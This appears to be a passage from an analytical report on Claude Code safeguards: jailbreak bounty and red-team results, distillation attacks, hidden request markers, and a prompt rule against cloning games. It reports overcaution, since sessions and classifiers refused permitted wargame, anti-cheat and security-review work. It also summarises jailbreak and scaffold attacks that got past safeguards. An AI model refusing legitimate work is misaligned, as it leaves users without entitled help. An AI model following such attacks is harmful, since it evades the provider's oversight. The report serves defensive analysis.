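A bug bounty run by Anthropic and Gray Swan was the closest test of what someone with a modified scaffold can do. Participants worked in a Claude Code scaffold, wrote their own system prompts and could add tools, which gave them much of the control a fork's owner has. By 5 June, the public contest had received about 100,000 attempts. Two of them succeeded, both on simpler tasks, and nobody found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks most or all tasks. A private contest against Fable 5 itself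 received 2,000 submissions, none successful.

These results probably make the safeguards look slightly stronger than they are. The public contest used Opus 4.8 with similar but not identical protection, and participants had no API access, so they couldn't automate their attacks as a fork's owner could.

Outside specialists got further. Within a few hours, testers at the UK AI Security Institute found a way to get the model to answer single hacking questions. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but not reliably a whole one. Trajectory Labs used a custom scaffold to exploit a Firefox flaw with Opus 4.8 under Fable-like safeguards, and needed five days to adapt its method to the final version. A scaffold can therefore help an attacker get past the server's safeguards, but this took skilled people days, and nothing in Anthropic's account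 suggests they used leaked code. Anthropic expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and plans to update them if a universal jailbreak becomes public.

Outside their four subjects, the classifiers seem to add very little protection. On single harmful requests across 16 policy areas, Fable 5 gave harmless answers 96.94% of the time on the API, compared with 97.09% for Mythos 5, a difference within the margin of error. Someone who asks a fork for help with stalking would mainly face the model's trained refusals and the risk of losing their account.

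### Bans and restricted models

A provider can compare accounts, which no safeguard on one user's machine can do. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which might look ordinary in a single account. The total also shows how much people can extract before a provider stops them.

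Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) gives early evidence that new methods have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. This is Anthropic's own estimate, and it presumably covers only the harvesting Anthropic knows about.

Copying a scaffold also doesn't give anyone access to a restricted model. Anthropic decides which accounts can use Mythos 5, and it planned a separate programme for vetted biologists. Security professionals can apply to its Cyber Verification Program to use Opus 4.8 for work that the classifiers would block on Fable 5.

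Access to the models can also be cut off centrally. On 12 June, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access on national security grounds, and it lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026). 机器之心's *实锤了：Claude Code偷查用户，时区、中国AI实验室全是关键词* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department could reimpose them if Anthropic broke its commitments. Nobody could have withdrawn the leaked scaffold from a whole class of users this way, because its copies run without Anthropic's permission.

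### Recognising the official program

A provider can try to distinguish its own program from a copy by checking information the program sends, such as its name and version, or a calculated code like the one Claude Code attached in the leaked source. The provider can also use what its server observes directly, including the account and the number, timing and content of its requests.

A code from the program is weaker evidence because the program runs on a machine that the user controls and the provider can't inspect. A correct code shows that the sender could produce it, but doesn't show that the program's permission checks are intact. A limit on the server doesn't depend on anything the program reports. If an account may send 1,000 requests a day, for example, the server counts them itself.

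Even if the provider could always identify the software sending a request, that alone would not show whether the user was misusing the model. An unfamiliar program is poor evidence of misuse, because honest developers write their own scaffolds for the API and a criminal can use the official Claude Code. Anthropic does not appear to have published how many modified copies of Claude Code it detects or whether it refuses their requests.

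### The hidden markers in Claude Code's requests

On 30 June 2026, two people separately reported that Claude Code was secretly marking some requests. One was a Reddit user who was trying to restore a disabled function, according to Clubic's *Du code secret et des marqueurs cachés* (2026). The other was Thereallo, a developer who had inspected the program for privacy reasons and reported the marking in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (2026).

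Claude Code includes a sentence with today's date in the system prompt. If the user had set the program to send requests through an address other than Anthropic's, it checked whether the computer was in a Chinese time zone and compared the address with a concealed list of Chinese companies, AI labs and resellers of Claude access. It then encoded the result in the date sentence by changing the date's punctuation and replacing the apostrophe in "Today's" with a near-identical character.

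The sentence could use two date formats and four apostrophes, so it could carry one of eight messages, or three bits. That is far less information than the source code and conversation that a request normally contains. The strongest objection was to the secrecy. Thereallo argued that a tool with access to a developer's files and command line depends on trust, and that Anthropic could have used an openly documented field instead. Belanger (2026), in *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance*, quoted a description of the tracking as a "serious breach of user trust".

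Thereallo also thought that the markers would do little to stop a determined adversary and would mostly affect developers with unusual but legitimate set-ups, such as a company's internal gateway. Checks that run on the user's machine generally have this weakness.

Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer who works on Claude Code, confirmed the markers existed. According to 屠's *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码* (2026), he described them as an experiment from March against unauthorised resale and distillation. He added that Anthropic had since deployed stronger measures and had been planning to remove the markers for some time. The company removed them in a release at the start of July. A week later, Malwarebytes noted that Anthropic had still not published a detailed explanation.

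Chinese users were losing their accounts at the same time. 虎嗅网's *Claude Code 被曝用隐写术标记中国用户 引发隐私信任危机* (2026) reported that Anthropic had banned almost all of them, and presented the markers as one way it had found them. The markers may have helped it find people who used resellers, but they can't explain bans on users who connected directly to Anthropic, because the program skipped the check for those users in the code Thereallo published.

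On 8 July, China's National Vulnerability Database, which is affiliated with the industry ministry, warned of a "security backdoor" in Claude Code. Chow (2026), in *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*, gives the affected versions as 2.1.91 to 2.1.196, from April to late June. The database advised users to uninstall them or upgrade to a version without the flagged code. Anthropic replied that people in China were not supposed to be using the product. *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026) reported that Alibaba had already told its employees it would ban Claude Code.

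"Backdoor" usually means a hidden way into a computer, and the markers didn't give anyone that kind of access. The warning also mentioned identity-related identifiers, which go beyond the three bits. This may have referred to the user's email address, which Claude Code could include in plain text in the same part of the prompt.

The leaked version, 2.1.88, is older than any version in the Chinese warning, so forks of it probably never sent the markers. Even if they did, the markers were designed to detect a suspicious route to Anthropic's servers rather than an altered program.

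### The rule against recreating existing games

In late October 2026, Claude Code began refusing some work on video games. Addy Osmani of Anthropic confirmed the cause in a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning*. The company had added two sentences to "Claude Code's prompt" for sessions that use Opus 5.5. They discourage the model from copying a specific game that someone else owns, because Anthropic's usage policy forbids using Claude to infringe intellectual property.

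The rule still allows original games and games in an established genre, according to 3DM's *Anthropic调整Claude Code指令 限制复刻特定既有游戏* (2026). It restricts copies of a particular game, even if the user changes the name or claims the work is original. The rule does not change the model's ability to program such a game.

Anthropic has confirmed what it changed, but there is still some doubt about how the text reached Claude Code. An affected developer called it "a server-side instruction" that the program had begun to receive around 27 October. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games*, found nothing about it in the program's changelog. The missing entry proves little, since Anthropic had also shipped the hidden markers in ordinary releases without announcing them. The text still more likely came from the server, because that fits the developer's account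 and free-code's README had already mentioned settings that Anthropic's servers push to the program.

"From the server" can mean that the server adds a rule's text to a request after the request arrives, or that it sends the text to the program, which inserts it. The difference hardly matters to a user of the official program, but it determines whether the rule applies to a fork.

| Measure | Where it takes effect | On a modified copy that uses Claude |
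|---|---|---|
| Request classifiers and fallback | Server | Still works |
| Account bans and restricted models | Server | Still works |
| Text that the server adds to a request | Server | Still arrives, and works if the model follows it |
| Text that the server sends for the program to insert | User's machine | Missing unless the copy fetches and inserts it |
| Code or marker that identifies the official program | The program creates it, the server reads it | Missing or unreliable unless the copy keeps it intact |

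Osmani's phrase "Claude Code's prompt" suggests that the program on the user's machine inserts the rule, since that program normally assembles the prompt. If so, a fork that still uses its prompt from March doesn't have the rule. Anthropic can change the text for all its official users in a day, but the change wouldn't reach that fork.

Enforcement has been uneven even in the official program. The owner of Conflict Simulations, who makes digital versions of board wargames for clients who own the games, told Anthropic that Claude sessions kept doing this work after the rule was reportedly introduced. They began refusing only when the developer asked Claude whether the rule affected the projects. New sessions on the same code then refused too, perhaps because the project's notes or history now contained the earlier refusal.

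This is typical of an instruction in a prompt, whose effect depends on what else the model has just read. Nothing in these reports suggests that a server classifier also blocks game copying. No published figures show how often Claude Code follows the rule or misapplies it.

### Where server control ends

A fork connected to another company's model goes through that company's server checks instead of Anthropic's. A company that hosts open weights for customers can also add its own checks. If the weights run on the user's own computer, no provider can close the account, send requests to a weaker model or add rules later.

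Distillation can copy some of a served model's abilities into a model the provider doesn't control. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Zhipu of distilling the cyber capabilities of leading US models, and argues that companies have released distilled models without safeguards proportionate to the models' abilities. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that argument, and the evidence on safeguards is mixed. In Khan and colleagues' test, GLM-5.3 Flash, a Zhipu model, responded unsafely exactly as often as Claude Haiku 4.5 when neither had a scaffold. That result is weak evidence about advanced hacking or biology, though.

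The value of server control therefore depends on how far the served model is ahead of open-weight models. Anthropic's classifiers can keep Mythos 5's skill at writing exploits from most attackers only until an open-weight model has the same skill.

### The case for moving safeguards to the server, and the objections

A safeguard on the server survives a leak, and the provider can also update it quickly. Two days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic changed how it handled requests about frontier AI development, so that they fall back to an Opus model, as other flagged requests do. The change needed no update on users' machines. By contrast, claw-code's developers took weeks to change an unsafe default, and the fix reached only people who installed a newer version.

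The server is much less suited to protecting users from their own agent. It could withhold a proposal to delete `~/photos-2019`, which would prevent any scaffold from running it. But the server sees only the text that the scaffold sends, so it may not be able to tell whether the user wants to keep the folder. A deny rule or a sandbox works without that information. Moving safeguards to the server therefore mainly protects potential victims of misuse, while honest users still depend on local checks.

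Privacy is a common objection to screening. The provider must receive the customer's text to answer it, but screening lets the provider use that text to judge the customer. That judgment can lead to more than a refusal. According to 机器之心, Anthropic promised the US government that it would report malicious activity it discovered, so a company that sends confidential security research through Claude has reason to ask what counts as malicious.

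Another objection is that outsiders can't inspect the classifiers, so the public depends on Anthropic's reports and on testers the company admits. By contrast, anyone can read the permission checks in the leaked source, and developers found the hidden markers by examining the program on their own computers. Keeping a classifier's details secret may make it harder to defeat, but that doesn't justify hiding its existence or its effects. Fable 5 users see a notice when another model has answered, which shows that a provider can disclose a block as it happens. But Anthropic didn't announce the markers or the game rule until users had found them.

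The safeguards also interfere with legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledged that it put robustness and coverage first to launch Fable 5 sooner, and would improve the classifiers' precision later. It reported that Fable 5 wrongly refused 0.01% of harmless requests on the API and 0.49% on claude.ai. Those requests were single questions on sensitive subjects, so the rates are weak evidence about long sessions of security work. Constantin reported that in October, Claude Code's cyber safeguards flagged one developer's anti-cheat code and another's security review of their own game.

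Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports a false-positive rate below 0.1% for the distillation classifiers and notes that Anthropic may charge for wrongly blocked requests. If the rate were 0.1% per request and errors were independent, a session of 100 requests would have about a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). In practice, errors probably cluster, so wrongful blocks would fall repeatedly on a few users and leave most unaffected.

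Verification can help those few, as it does in Anthropic's programme for security professionals. The wargame developer asked for something similar for people with a right to the games they work on. Anthropic's support bot replied that the policy applied to all customers without exception, but the company later passed the developer's tickets to its staff.
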